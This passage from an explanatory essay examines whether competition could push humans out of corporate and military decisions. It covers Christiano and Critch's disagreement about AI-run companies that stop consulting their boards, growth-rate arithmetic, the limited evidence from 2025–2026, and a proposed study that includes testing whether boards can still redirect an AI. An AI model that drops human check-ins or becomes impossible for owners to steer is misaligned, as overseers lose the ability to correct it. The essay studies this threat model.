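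Christiano also questioned Critch's story, asking why an AI that really serves a company's shareholders would stop paying them or fail to warn the board about where things were heading. He argued that competition may force companies to produce efficiently, but it doesn't determine who receives the proceeds. Critch replied that the board itself would have told the AI to stop checking in, because meetings slowed the company down. Every board would want the others to resume the meetings, but a board that did so alone would put its company at a disadvantage.

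Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about how much efficiency a company loses by keeping people involved. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one that consults its board grows 5 percent a year. If the other grows 7 percent, it will have 55 percent of their combined size after ten years and 72 percent after fifty. If it grows 25 percent, it will have 85 percent after ten years and 97 percent after twenty. With the smaller gap, the cautious company keeps growing and governments have decades to respond. Christiano thought that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even in the long run. Critch thought the loss could be considerable early on, when companies that care only about growth might quickly overtake the rest.

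### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

None of these works gives direct evidence that organisations are already losing because they keep people in charge. Critch's production web is a story, Hendrycks calls his scenario speculative, and Kulveit and colleagues give no data for their prediction that companies with strict oversight will fall behind. Hill and Gerras don't compare armies that keep human approval with armies that have dropped it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only active loss of control, so it doesn't address whether competition is pushing people out of decisions.

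The closest thing to a test is a set of experiments, described in Military Strategy Magazine, in which the US Army War College tried language models for military planning with army staff officers. The models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember things over long periods. A headquarters that let those models plan alone would probably have done badly. But models improve quickly, and the experiments did not pit a headquarters that required human approval against one that didn't.

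Fast trading shows that firms lose if they wait for human approval, but only in races that last millionths of a second. Higher sales after a company adopts AI aren't evidence that waiting for approval makes companies lose, because its managers may still approve everything important.

A better study would follow similar companies that use the same AI, some of which require a manager to approve prices, hiring and contracts. It would compare their profits over several years, including the cost of mistakes. Even then, companies whose managers felt confident enough to drop approval might have been better run from the start. The researchers would also have to track failures. If ten companies dropped approval and three went bankrupt, a survey of the other seven would make the decision look safer than it was. Profits also wouldn't show whether the owners of the most successful company could still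 change its direction. The researchers would have to test that separately, for instance by having the board order a change the AI had advised against.
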